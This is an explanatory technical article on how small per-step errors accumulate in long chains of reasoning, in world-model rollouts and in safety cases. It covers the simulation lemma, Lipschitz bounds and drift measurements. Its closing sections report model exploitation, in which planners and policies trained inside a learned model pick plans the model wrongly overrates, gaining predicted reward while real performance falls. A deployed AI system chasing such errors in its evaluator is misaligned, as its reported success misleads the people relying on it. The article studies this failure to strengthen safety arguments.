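# How small errors accumulate in safety arguments made of many approximate steps

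## How small errors combine over many steps

Compounding error is the growth of small inaccuracies over many steps, where each step starts from the result of the one before. It is an old problem in numerical analysis. A computer that solves an equation in small time steps makes a slight error at each step, and the final error can be far larger than any of them. Arguments about the safety of AI systems often chain together many steps that each hold only approximately, so their strength depends on how the approximation errors add up.

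Suppose a model predicts how a power grid will behave one second ahead. To predict ten minutes ahead, an operator runs the model 600 times, using each prediction as the input for the next. Any error in an early prediction then becomes part of the input to all the later ones.

A driving program that learns from recordings of a human driver has a related problem. It may copy the driver almost perfectly in situations the recordings contain. But one wrong turn of the wheel can leave the car at an angle to its lane that the human was never in, so the program has no example to copy.

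Written arguments can also go wrong in many places. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case about cyberattacks, whose top claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim is supported by two subclaims, that the system would not make conventional attackers more dangerous and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. These rest on further claims, including that detecting a novel type of attack and taking the system offline would take at most seven days. Each of these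 claims is open to some doubt.

A step is one prediction, action or inference in such a chain. The horizon, H, is the number of steps. The per-step error, ε, is how wrong a single step is, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how it is measured and which situations it covers. It can be a distance, a probability of making a mistake, or a difference between two probability distributions. It can be an average over the situations in the training data, or a limit that holds in every situation the system might reach, which is a much stronger condition.

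A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Its value is the expected total reward it collects. A common measure of error in a model's predicted probabilities is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If a model gives rain a 30% chance and the true chance is 32%, the distance is 0.02. Total variation distance is half the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all outcomes (here 0.02 for rain plus 0.02 for no rain, or 0.04).

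### Damped, kept or amplified

Suppose a model's prediction has drifted a distance eₙ from the true state after n steps. During the next step the system's own dynamics carry that gap forward, multiplying it by at most some factor L, and the model adds a fresh error of at most ε. Hence

eₙ₊₁ ≤ L·eₙ + ε.

Gross (2026), in *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models*, applies this recursion, which is standard in numerical analysis, to models that forecast physical systems. Starting from no error at all, it unrolls to

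eₙ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

Each term is the contribution of one step, and the oldest error is multiplied by the highest power of L. Suppose the chain runs for 1,000 steps and the model's per-step accuracy is the same for every value of L, with ε = 0.001. With L = 0.9, the sum levels off at ε/(1 − L) = 0.01 within about fifty steps. With L = 1, errors don't fade, and the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. With L = 1.01, the bound is about 2,100.

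L describes whether the system shrinks, preserves or amplifies a deviation. A marble nudged inside a bowl rolls back towards the bottom, so the deviation shrinks (L below 1). On a flat table, the marble stays where it was nudged (L = 1). On the crest of a hill, a tiny nudge can change which side the marble rolls down, and the gap between the two possible paths keeps widening (L above 1) until the marble reaches the bottom. If all of a system's states lie within 10 units of each other, an error bound of 2,100 means only that the prediction has become worthless.

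Real systems seldom have a single L. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured how deviations grew in twelve simulated robot tasks. Goyal added a small error to the action at a chosen state, replayed the later actions unchanged, and tracked how far the run diverged from the original. In most states the change was too small or too noisy to classify, but among the rest, growth was more common than decay. In human demonstrations of three of the tasks, the median rates correspond to an L between about 1.009 and 1.017, which increases a deviation by a quarter to a half over the 24 steps measured. These rates can't be extrapolated to 1,000 steps, because most of the growth came early and short measurements overstate the long-run rate. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a robot's surroundings will dampen its errors. Letting the robot's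 policy choose a new action after every step rarely turned growth into clear decay.

In Gross's derivation, L depends on both the sensitivity of the true system and the rate at which the model's one-step error increases as the prediction moves away from the data. A model whose error rises quickly in unfamiliar states can therefore produce exponential error growth even when the true system is stable. Testing the model only along true trajectories would miss this.

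Checking a model against itself does not help much either. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) reaches the same recursion for learned steps that each replace a stretch of finer computation. One could test such a model by comparing the result of one long step with that of two short ones, but the results can agree and both be wrong.

Reducing the error added at each step extends a forecast much less when old errors also grow. Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches 0.1. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1, the recursion guarantees 100 useful steps, and cutting ε to a tenth raises that to 1,000. With L = 1.01, it guarantees 70 steps, and the same cut raises that only to about 240. Each further tenfold cut adds roughly 230 steps. The same limit applies to *Cycle-World* (2026), a method for generating long videos. In its analysis, the training method reduces the error added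 at each step (ε) but leaves the factor that multiplies old errors (L) unchanged.

### Where quadratic growth comes from

The recursion gives the error at one moment. In many tasks, however, the error at every moment adds to the total loss, so an error that grows linearly can produce a total loss that grows quadratically.

Let ε now be the probability that an imitator makes a mistake at a given step while it is still on the expert's path. The probability that it has left the path by step t is at most tε, which grows linearly. Suppose also that it never finds its way back, and that each step off the path costs 1. The expected cost of the whole run is then at most

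ε + 2ε + … + Hε = εH(H + 1)/2,

or roughly half of εH². If the chance of a mistake is exactly 0.001 at each step, the expected cost is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the cost. The quadratic phase ends once most runs have gone astray, because a run of H steps cannot cost more than H. At 1,000 steps the expected cost is about 370, against 500 from the formula.

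The quadratic growth depends on two assumptions, neither of which holds for every system. If the imitator could recover within a few steps, each mistake would add a fixed amount to the total error, which would then grow linearly. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established the quadratic bound for policies that copy an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gave a linear bound for cases where the expert could recover and the learner also trains on the states it reaches itself. The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's value when that value is computed with an imperfect model. Its bound contains a squared horizon for a similar reason, since the drift grows with time and the value sums it over time.

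The same pattern appears if one sums the errors of the damping recursion over all the steps, again with ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000:

| L | What happens to a deviation | Error at the last step | Sum over all steps | Growth of the sum with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | damped | 0.01 | 10 | linear |
| 1 | kept | 1 | 500 | quadratic |
| 1.01 | amplified | 2,100 | 212,000 | exponential |

Error does not grow exponentially when it is measured as total variation distance. Applying the same transition rule to two distributions over states cannot increase this distance, so L is at most 1. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) show that if a model's next-state probabilities are within ε of the true ones in every state, its distribution after t steps is within tε of the true distribution. They also derive a tighter limit of 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ by tracking how much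 the two distributions still overlap. For 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001, the first limit is 1, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1, and the second is 0.63.

This does not make an unstable system any safer to predict. Total variation distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are, so a car a centimetre out of place counts the same as one a kilometre out of place. A deterministic model that is always a millimetre off has a total variation error of 1 from the first step. The measure suits systems with a modest number of distinct states, but for continuous motion a physical distance is usually more informative, despite the trouble with L.

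### Errors that partly cancel

In the recursion's worst case, every new error pushes in the same direction as the earlier ones. Independent errors of random sign partly cancel instead. If L is 1 and each of these errors has mean zero and typical size ε, their variances add, and the typical total after H steps is ε√H. For 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001, the typical total is about 0.03, compared with 1 in the worst case.

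Rounding errors in computer arithmetic often accumulate more slowly than the worst case allows. For a sum of n products, the classical worst-case bound on the error grows in proportion to n. A model with independent, zero-mean errors predicts growth proportional to √n, and *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) reports that this prediction matches observed errors far better.

Learned systems are less reassuring. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that learn from recorded data how much reward each action will eventually bring. Along a fixed path with a known end, the error in the estimate at the start is exactly the sum of the one-step errors. If these have mean zero and are only weakly correlated, the typical total over H steps grows as √H. Methods that learn from several recorded actions at a time shorten the chain, but where those actions were poor,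 the methods introduce a bias that always has the same sign, and the total error can grow in proportion to H. Even in the favourable case, Xu and colleagues point out, a small training loss does not guarantee a small total error, because the loss measures the error in one step and the total also depends on the number of steps.

A learned model's errors are likely to be biased because the same function makes every prediction. If it underestimates friction at step 10, it probably does so at step 11. Gross offers the random-sign calculation as a heuristic for errors caused by quickly changing observation noise, and applying it to other errors would require specific evidence. A safety argument that relies on √H should therefore include a measurement of how errors at different steps correlate.

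Whether errors can cancel also depends on how they are measured. *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion* (2026) analyses models that generate a sequence in several steps, and scores each step by a divergence, a non-negative measure of the gap between two distributions. An error in a later step therefore cannot offset one in an earlier step, and the divergence for the whole run is at least as large as that of its worst step.

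### The probability that something fails

When each step either holds or fails, the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' separate failure probabilities. This is the union bound, and it applies whether or not the steps are independent. If they are independent, the probability that no step fails is the product of their separate probabilities of success, which is the product rule.

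If each of 100 steps fails with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is at most 10%, by the union bound. If the steps are independent, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If they are dependent, it can be as high as 10%, when no two failures ever happen together, or as low as 0.1%, when all the steps always fail together. So for a chain in which every step must hold, assuming independence can understate the risk only slightly while the sum of the failure probabilities is small. At 1,000 steps, the union bound reaches 100% and is useless, while the calculation for independent steps gives about 63%.

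The individual probabilities are more doubtful than the rule for combining them. A step that fails once in a thousand trials on its own may fail more often on the inputs it receives from earlier steps. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) applies the union bound to models that carry out many-step plans, and requires each step's guarantee to hold for every correct history that could precede that step. When applied to the premises of a safety case, the same bound is called the "sum of doubts".

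"Compounding error" can mean that a quantity drifts or that a conclusion becomes less likely to be true. A model that is off by a millimetre at each of 1,000 steps can end up a metre off in every run. If each step instead has an independent 0.001 chance of failure, about 37% of runs have no failures and 63% have at least one. Errors in a quantity can shrink, cancel out or grow rapidly, but the probability of failure can't exceed 1, and one false premise doesn't correct another.

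Safety arguments usually need both kinds of calculation, because a claim may itself contain a number. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right on 19 out of 20 such days. That 95% success rate is separate from the forecast itself. Similarly, "the prediction error stays below 0.01" is a claim about a quantity, and it depends on the premises that L is at most 0.9 and ε is at most 0.001 in every state the system reaches. If an assessor gives each premise a 2% chance of being false, there is up to a 4% chance that the argument for this limit fails. If either premise is false, the recursion no longer guarantees that the error stays anywhere near 0.01.

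## From an inaccurate model to an inaccurate prediction: the simulation lemma

Developers can estimate how well a policy will do before deploying it by running it inside a world model, a learned predictor of what happens after a given action, and adding up the rewards it collects. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on the error in that total, based on how wrong the model is about a single step.

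Kearns and Singh proved the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), where they needed it for an algorithm that builds a model of an unknown environment as it explores. They describe both the environment and the model as Markov decision processes. Such a process has states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. The lemma compares two processes that have the same states and actions but slightly different rewards and transition probabilities.

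Many tasks have no fixed end, so the sum of their rewards could be infinite. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps the sum finite by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its original size. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted sum is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this case. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) therefore serves as the horizon.

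Suppose that in every state and for every action, the model's next-state probabilities are within a total variation distance ε of the true ones, and its rewards are within ε_R. For any policy and any starting state, the value in the model then differs from the true value by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)².

*A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the lemma in this modern form, but measures the transition error by the L1 distance, which is 2ε, and halves the second term to match. Kearns and Singh instead limited the error in each transition probability separately. That condition gets harder to meet as the number of states grows. With 1,000 possible next states, errors of 0.00001 in each probability can add up to a total variation distance of 0.005.

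### Why the horizon appears twice

The usual proof relates the policy's value in one state to its value in the next. We ignore reward errors for now and let D be the largest gap, over all states, between the policy's true value and its value in the model. The value of a state is the reward collected there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The model can get that expected value wrong in two ways.

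It may give the wrong chances of reaching each next state. Values range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so moving a probability of ε from the best state to the worst changes the expected value by at most ε/(1 − γ). The model may also misjudge what the next state is worth, by at most D. Hence

D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD,

and solving for D gives γε/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) bounds the loss from a single misdirected step, since the policy may lose every later reward. The other comes from adding up these losses over all the steps at which the model could be wrong. A reward error is multiplied by only one factor, because it doesn't change which states the policy reaches. With γ = 0.99, the bound implies that a reward error of 0.005 changes the value by at most 0.5, and a transition error of 0.005 changes it by at most 49.5.

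For ε = 0.025, the bound is 247.5, although no value can exceed 100. The proof adds another ε of misdirected probability at every step, as if every earlier step had gone right. After 40 steps the total reaches 1, and later steps push it higher. This overcounts the loss, because a run that has already lost all its future rewards can't lose them again.

### Following the overlap

Lobel and Parr avoid this double counting by tracking how much probability the model still gets right, measured by the overlap between its distribution and the true one. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals one minus the total variation distance. In the earlier example, with 30% and 32% chances of rain, the overlap is 0.30 for rain plus 0.68 for no rain, or 0.98.

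The policy starts in the same state in the model and in reality, so the overlap is 1 at first. At any step, the two processes share some probability of being in each state. From each state, their next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε, so at least that fraction of the shared probability is still shared one step later. The total overlap is therefore multiplied by at least 1 − ε at each step, and after t steps it is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. Runs that have diverged may reach the same state again, but that can only increase the overlap.

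Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards at step t can differ by at most the part that doesn't overlap, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Discounting these differences and adding them over all steps gives a new limit on the error in the value:

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

If the rewards are wrong too, the numerator of the second fraction becomes 1 − ε_R. With exact rewards and γ = 0.99, the two bounds compare as follows:

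| Transition error ε | Bound from the usual proof | Bound from the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.005 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.025 | 247.5 (above the maximum of 100) | 71.2 |

When ε is much smaller than 1 − γ, the bounds nearly agree and the error does grow with the square of the horizon. Lobel and Parr show that the older bound is the best possible linear approximation to theirs for small errors. As ε grows, their bound levels off towards the highest possible value.

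The new bound cannot be improved under the same assumptions, because a simple pair of processes attains it. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives none. In the real process, a policy that starts in the rewarding state stays there forever, for a value of 100. In the model, it has a probability ε at every step of moving permanently to the other state. With ε = 0.005, the value in the model is 66.9, an error of 33.1.

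Lobel and Parr interpret the error as a change in the discount factor. One can think of discounting as a 1% chance, at each step, that the process ends. The model's error raises that chance to about 1.5%, and the expected total falls by a third. The example also works with the model and reality swapped, which is the more worrying case for safety. If the model omits a small real chance of permanent failure, it predicts 100, but the policy collects 66.9 on average.

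*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how developers train simulators, since a sharper analysis of the same error cannot help. Facts that the lemma ignores, such as evidence that the system recovers from mistakes, could also improve a guarantee. The error in the two-state example is so large because no transition leads back to the state that gives reward.

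### Costs at every step and events that happen once

For a run of H steps without discounting, the usual proof limits the error to εH(H − 1)/2, and Lobel and Parr's argument lowers this to

H − (1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ)/ε.

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the older bound is 4.95 and the exact worst case is about 4.8, out of a possible total of 100.

Many safety claims concern a single event, such as whether a reactor overheats at any time during a run. Fixing the policy turns a Markov decision process into a Markov chain, a process with chances but no choices. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a limit for two chains whose transition probabilities differ by at most ε in the sense used here. The probability of any event that depends on the first H steps differs between them by at most

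1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ,

which is at most Hε. The event can involve the whole history, for example that the temperature stays above a limit for three steps in a row. Over 100 steps with ε = 0.001, the two probabilities differ by at most 9.5 percentage points. If the model puts the chance of overheating at 1%, the true chance is at most about 10.5%.

So the error in the probability of an event grows linearly with the horizon, as long as Hε is small, while the error in the total reward grows quadratically, because a longer run raises both the chance that the model's trajectory diverges from the real one and the amount of reward that can be mispredicted. The model doesn't necessarily predict events more accurately, though. In the same example, the probability is off by up to 9.5 percentage points, and the total reward by at most 4.8% of its maximum.

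The distinction matters when someone extends a safety claim to a longer run. Suppose a fault at a chemical plant causes a leak that continues until the end of the run. Doubling the run's length then roughly quadruples the possible error in the predicted amount leaked, but only doubles the possible error in the predicted probability of a leak. An explosion that ends the run and costs a fixed amount C adds at most C(1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ) to the error in expected cost.

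Even with linear growth, bounding the risk of a rare disaster requires a very accurate model. To show that the chance of an explosion over 100 steps is below one in a million, this bound requires ε below 0.00000001, even if the model predicts no explosions at all. A larger error would be hard to detect by watching the real system run. Bian and Abate calculate how often an observer who sees a single run could correctly guess which of two such chains produced it, if a coin toss decided between them. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, even the best possible observer guesses right at most 54.8% of the time.

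The guarantee requires a time limit. If an accident has a chance of ε at every step in reality but no chance in the model, it is certain to happen eventually, while the model predicts that it never will. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of three states that behave within ε of one another at each step but eventually reach a goal with probabilities of 0, ½ and 1. Such an example exists for any ε above zero.

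Spork and colleagues describe a bound that applies if the process is certain to settle, meaning that the event either happens or becomes impossible, and if exactly the same states rule the event out for good in the model and in reality. The event's probabilities in the model and in reality then differ by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the process settles. If the process has a 1% chance of settling at each step, it takes 100 steps on average, and an ε of 0.001 can shift the probability by 0.1. In their example, which attains the bound, this would change a 50% chance to 40%. Requiring the states to match exactly is a strong premise for a safety argument, since the model must never classify a state as permanently safe when it isn't.

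The same linear growth applies to any score that depends only on how a run ends. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) uses the lemma to analyse a simulated test of AI agents. The agent manages two workers in Cairo over chat and tries to get as many working desk lamps as possible built and delivered before a deadline. A language model simulates the workers, the shops and the city. Ahmed and Khalil show that the expected scores in the simulation and in the real city differ by at most the highest possible score times the sum of the expected one-step errors.

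The proof compares the real and simulated projects as they run side by side. As long as their histories are identical, the agent takes the same action in both, so the chance that they diverge at the next step is the simulator's error in that situation. After they diverge, the proof assumes the worst case, in which one project earns the highest possible score and the other earns nothing. Because the proof compares whole histories, it doesn't need the assumption that only the current state matters.

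*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives a similar limit for a system that simulates the outcome of an action and then has a separate evaluator score the final state. With scores between 0 and 1, the error is at most Hε plus the evaluator's own error. The evaluator scores only the final state, so its error is added once, however long the simulation is.

### Choosing a plan inside the model

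The lemma applies to a policy that someone has already chosen. Developers also use models to search for the policy with the highest predicted value. The policy they select can fall short of the best one by up to twice the lemma's error bound, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the selected one.

Let π* be the policy that is best in reality and π̂ the one that is best in the model. The true value lost by using π̂ is the sum of three differences:

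- the true value of π* minus its value in the model
- the value of π* in the model minus the value of π̂ in the model
- the value of π̂ in the model minus its true value.

The middle difference is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. The lemma bounds each of the other two, so the loss is at most twice the bound for a single policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, the loss is at most 66.2 out of 100.

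An example with two plans comes fairly close. The better plan actually earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly adds a 0.5% chance of permanent failure at each step, and so values the plan at 66.9. The other plan earns 0.67 per step. The model predicts that these rewards will never stop, so it values this plan at 67 and ranks it slightly higher. In fact, this second plan has the 0.5% chance of permanent failure at each step, and its true value is about 45. Choosing it therefore loses 55, though the model is off by only 0.005 at any step.

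The older bound is useful here only when the model error is much smaller. *CyberWorld* (2026), a method for training automated cyber defence with a learned world model, uses a version with an extra factor of 2. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, doubling that version gives a possible loss of 39,600ε, which exceeds the highest possible value of 100 once ε passes about 0.0025. If ε is a total variation distance, doubling Lobel and Parr's bound gives a limit of about 40 at the same ε.

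In practice, a model's errors about different policies may be similar, in which case they partly cancel when one compares the policies. A model that undervalues every policy by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this with 45 policies for each of two simulated robots, over runs of 500 steps. The learned model's ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.96 for one robot and 0.80 for the other, where 1 would mean the same order. When two policies came from the same training run, the error in the predicted difference between them was 67% of their combined individual errors for one robot and 11% for the other.

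Ariq and Ahmad then took ten of the policies for each robot and trained them further inside the fixed model. The policies' real performance fell on average, by more than the model predicted. One policy's true reward dropped from 328.8 to 150.0, while its predicted reward rose from 371.6 to 372.9. So a model's success at ranking existing policies is weak evidence that it can safely be used to search for new ones.

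*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some mistaken rankings are almost unavoidable. Suppose a set of policies includes all the small variations of some policy. Then the model puts some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless its ranking of the whole set is exactly right or all the policies have the same value, either in the model or in reality.

The lemma limits the size of such a reversal, which may be too small to matter. If one policy's predicted lead over another is more than twice the bound, that policy really is better. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, a lead of 2 points out of 100 is enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a "safe horizon", within which a relaxed version of the guarantee holds.

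### Where the model has to be accurate

The ε in the lemma is the largest error over all states and actions. Luo and colleagues note that a bound on this error is hard to achieve or check in practice. Training reduces the average error over recorded data, which can be small even when the error in a rare situation is large. Suppose one recorded moment in 1,000 shows an icy road, and a driving model is completely wrong about ice and perfect about everything else. Its average error is 0.001 on the recorded data, but 0.5 under a policy that prefers a mountain road and spends half its time on ice.

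The lemma's condition is stronger than necessary, since an error in a state the policy never reaches does no harm. Ariq and Ahmad give an exact formula for the error in a policy's value. It is 1/(1 − γ) times the model's one-step error, averaged over the states and actions that the policy encounters in reality, with later ones discounted. A wrong transition affects this average only to the extent that it changes the model's prediction of later reward, and errors of opposite sign can cancel.

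Unfortunately, the average is taken over the states the policy will meet in reality, which developers don't know before they deploy it. A policy trained inside the model is especially likely to differ from the one that collected the data, because its training rewards it for seeking out states that the model overvalues. There may be little data on those states.

Luo and colleagues present a second version of the lemma that uses the average error over the data and adds a penalty for how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data. They measure both by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The penalty is large for long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it alone exceeds 100 unless the divergence between the two policies is below about 0.0000125 in every state, so the guarantee covers only policies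 that behave almost exactly like the one that collected the data.

Kearns and Singh instead divide states into known and unknown. A state counts as known once the algorithm has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. The model redirects every transition to an unknown state to a single extra state, which gives no reward and which the policy can never leave. Rewards are never negative in their setting, so this replacement cannot raise a policy's value. If the model predicts a high value, the policy can achieve that value within the known states, where the lemma's condition holds.

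This makes it possible to check the condition, but meeting it takes a lot of data. The required number of visits to each state grows with the fourth power of both the number of states and the horizon, so doubling the horizon requires at least 16 times as many visits. A table of visits is also impossible when there are too many states to visit each one, as with camera images or conversations.

Ahmed and Khalil tried to make their simulation accurate where it mattered by building it from a real attempt at the task. In that attempt, one of the agents they later tested managed two human workers in Cairo, and the simulator received the record of what those workers saw. Ahmed and Khalil then checked how much of the simulated activity involved the 23 businesses from the real attempt. When the agent had no advice about where to buy parts, 67% of the simulator's log entries that named a business named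 only those 23. When it had advice, 75% did. For shops that nobody had contacted, the simulator relied on made-up but plausible facts, and none of their checks could measure the resulting error.

Technicians had missed a promised time in three of the five recorded cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 85%. Ahmed and Khalil calculate that estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 65 cases, or 13 real attempts of the same kind. They didn't estimate the simulator's one-step errors, so they can't use their bound to calculate how far a simulated score might be from the real one.

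## Prediction errors in learned world models over many steps

Developers usually train a world model to predict one step ahead. The model receives a recorded state and action and predicts the next state, and training reduces the difference between the prediction and what actually happened. To predict further ahead, developers feed each prediction back in as the next input. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout, and its growing departure from reality is called rollout drift.

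Part of the drift is old error carried forward, as in the damping recursion. The rest arises because the model trained only on real states, but a few steps into a rollout its inputs contain its own mistakes. Suppose a video model draws a slightly blurred cup. If no training clip contained a cup like that, the model never learned how to continue from it, and the next frame may be worse. *AlayaWorld* (2026), which presents a system for generating playable video worlds, describes this as a mismatch between clean training histories and self-generated ones.

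Short tests can miss drift entirely, because training or testing on only the first H₁ steps gives no information about failures that begin later (*LongForcing*, 2026). Suppose a model never drifts in its first 100 steps and has a 1% chance of starting to drift at each step after that. It passes every 100-step test, but 87% of its rollouts have started to drift by step 300.

### The Lipschitz bound

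Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the drift for a fixed sequence of actions. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation distance, it depends on how far apart the outcomes are.

The Lipschitz constant of a transition rule, K, is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If the model's one-step error is at most Δ in every state and for every action, its error after n steps is at most

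Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

This has the form of the damping recursion, except that K can be the model's constant or the real system's, whichever is smaller. The proof compares the imagined state with the real one through an intermediate state, which can be chosen in two ways. It can be the state the model would predict from the real state, in which case the old gap passes through the model and the new error is the model's error at a real state. It can also be the state the real system would reach from the imagined state. The old gap then passes through the real system, and the new error is the model's error at an imagined state.

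A stable real system keeps the drift small only if the model is also accurate in the states it predicts. That condition fails in the case Gross describes, where errors grow exponentially although the real system is stable. Developers who have tested a model only along real trajectories have to bound the drift using the model's own Lipschitz constant, which limits how much one step can amplify an error. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers gives an upper limit on this constant, though the product may be far too high.

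The bound is informative when K is at most 1, or only slightly above 1 over a short rollout. In an example from Asadi and colleagues, a character moves around a small grid with walls, and K is 2 because a wall can block the character in one position but not in a neighbouring one. If the model's constant is also 2, the bound after 20 steps is about a million times Δ, far more than the width of the grid. A better proof cannot remove the exponential growth in general, because the error equals the bound exactly when a system multiplies its state by K at each step and the model does the same but also adds Δ.

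A similar formula limits the error in a policy's value. If a small change of state changes the reward by at most K_R times as much, the error is at most

γK_RΔ/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)),

provided that γK is below 1. With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying K_RΔ is about 900 for K = 0.9, 9,900 for K = 1 and 990,000 for K = 1.01. Just above that, the formula gives no limit at all. The actions in this analysis are fixed in advance, but a policy that reacts to deviations can also dampen them. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a bound of the same shape in which the growth factor depends on the policy and the model together.

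Asadi and colleagues tested whether limiting K helps. They trained models of two simple control tasks, a pole balanced on a cart and a pendulum, and capped the size of the network's weights. They then trained policies inside these models and tested them on the actual tasks. An intermediate cap worked best in both. This fits the theory, since a very tight cap stops the model from fitting even a single step (Δ rises) and a loose one lets errors grow (K rises).

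### Measurements of drift

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, recorded 450 steps of a simulated one-legged robot hopping, then replayed the same actions 1,000 times in a learned model. The predictions drifted further and further apart, and the regular hopping motion became hard to recognise.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, compared four kinds of model on tasks whose rules are known exactly. All four were trained on the same randomly collected runs. In the test, each model received 10 real steps and then predicted the next 90, with only the actions as further input. The table gives the mean squared error for three of the tasks. The units differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

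| Model | Spinning object | Rotating object | Pong (video game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state-space model | 341.6 | 0.084 | 1,095 |
| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.023 | 546 |
| Diffusion model | 2.3 | 0.0012 | 333 |
| Neural differential equation | 0.63 | 0.0000001 | 2,684 |

The neural differential equation, which predicts how fast the state is changing, was by far the most accurate on smooth physical motion. But Li and colleagues found that its error grew exponentially as they lengthened the rollouts, while the errors of the other three models changed less. Its error started so low that it could still be the most accurate over 90 steps, but that doesn't show it would be over 900. On the spinning task, errors eventually fell, probably because damping in the real system brought the object to rest, rather than because of anything the model did.

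*PAN* (2025) reports that in large video models, too, good single steps did not imply long-run stability. Every model in its comparison lost consistency over long rollouts, at widely varying rates. PAN is also a world model, and its frame generator is built from an existing video generator, Wan-2.1. PAN was stable over long rollouts and Wan-2.1 was not, so the paper credits the stability to the rest of PAN's design, including an internal state that persists from step to step. *Nano World Models* (2026) found that spending more computation on each frame improved long rollouts, but errors still accumulated.

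These results don't yet give a reliable figure for how far ahead a given model can predict accurately. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers have no standard way to measure drift. They might stop trusting a rollout when the image degrades, when a statistical score diverges, or when people can tell it from real video. None of these is enough for a safety argument, because a sharp and convincing video can still show a car stopping in time when the real car would not.

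### Plans that depend on the model's mistakes

So far the actions have been given in advance. A planner instead chooses them by searching for the plan that the model rates highest, and this search tends to select plans that the model overrates.

Suppose a planner compares 500 familiar plans, each actually worth 50, with 500 unfamiliar plans, each worth 40. The model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 for the familiar plans and 15 for the unfamiliar ones. The highest estimate will be about 65 among the familiar plans and about 86 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will nearly always choose an unfamiliar plan, which is worth 10 less. The errors would tend to cancel in an average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which usually has a large positive error.

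Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions that the model gets wrong and using them to achieve high predicted rewards that do not carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces this use of "exploit" to a 1996 paper on control by Jeff Schneider.

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a planner for a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube. They trained it against two world models that predict compact internal states instead of images. Inspecting the failures, they found that one model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. A better search could not have prevented these failures, because the plan was excellent under the model's predictions.

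Sommer and Schilling then ran the planner in the task itself, retrained the models on what happened, and retrained the planner. Success over 25 actions rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other. The second improvement is larger than it looks, because doing nothing already succeeds 56% of the time in this test and the retraining closed more than half of the gap between 85.3% and 100%. Some exploitation remained, and Sommer and Schilling could not say when it would recur.

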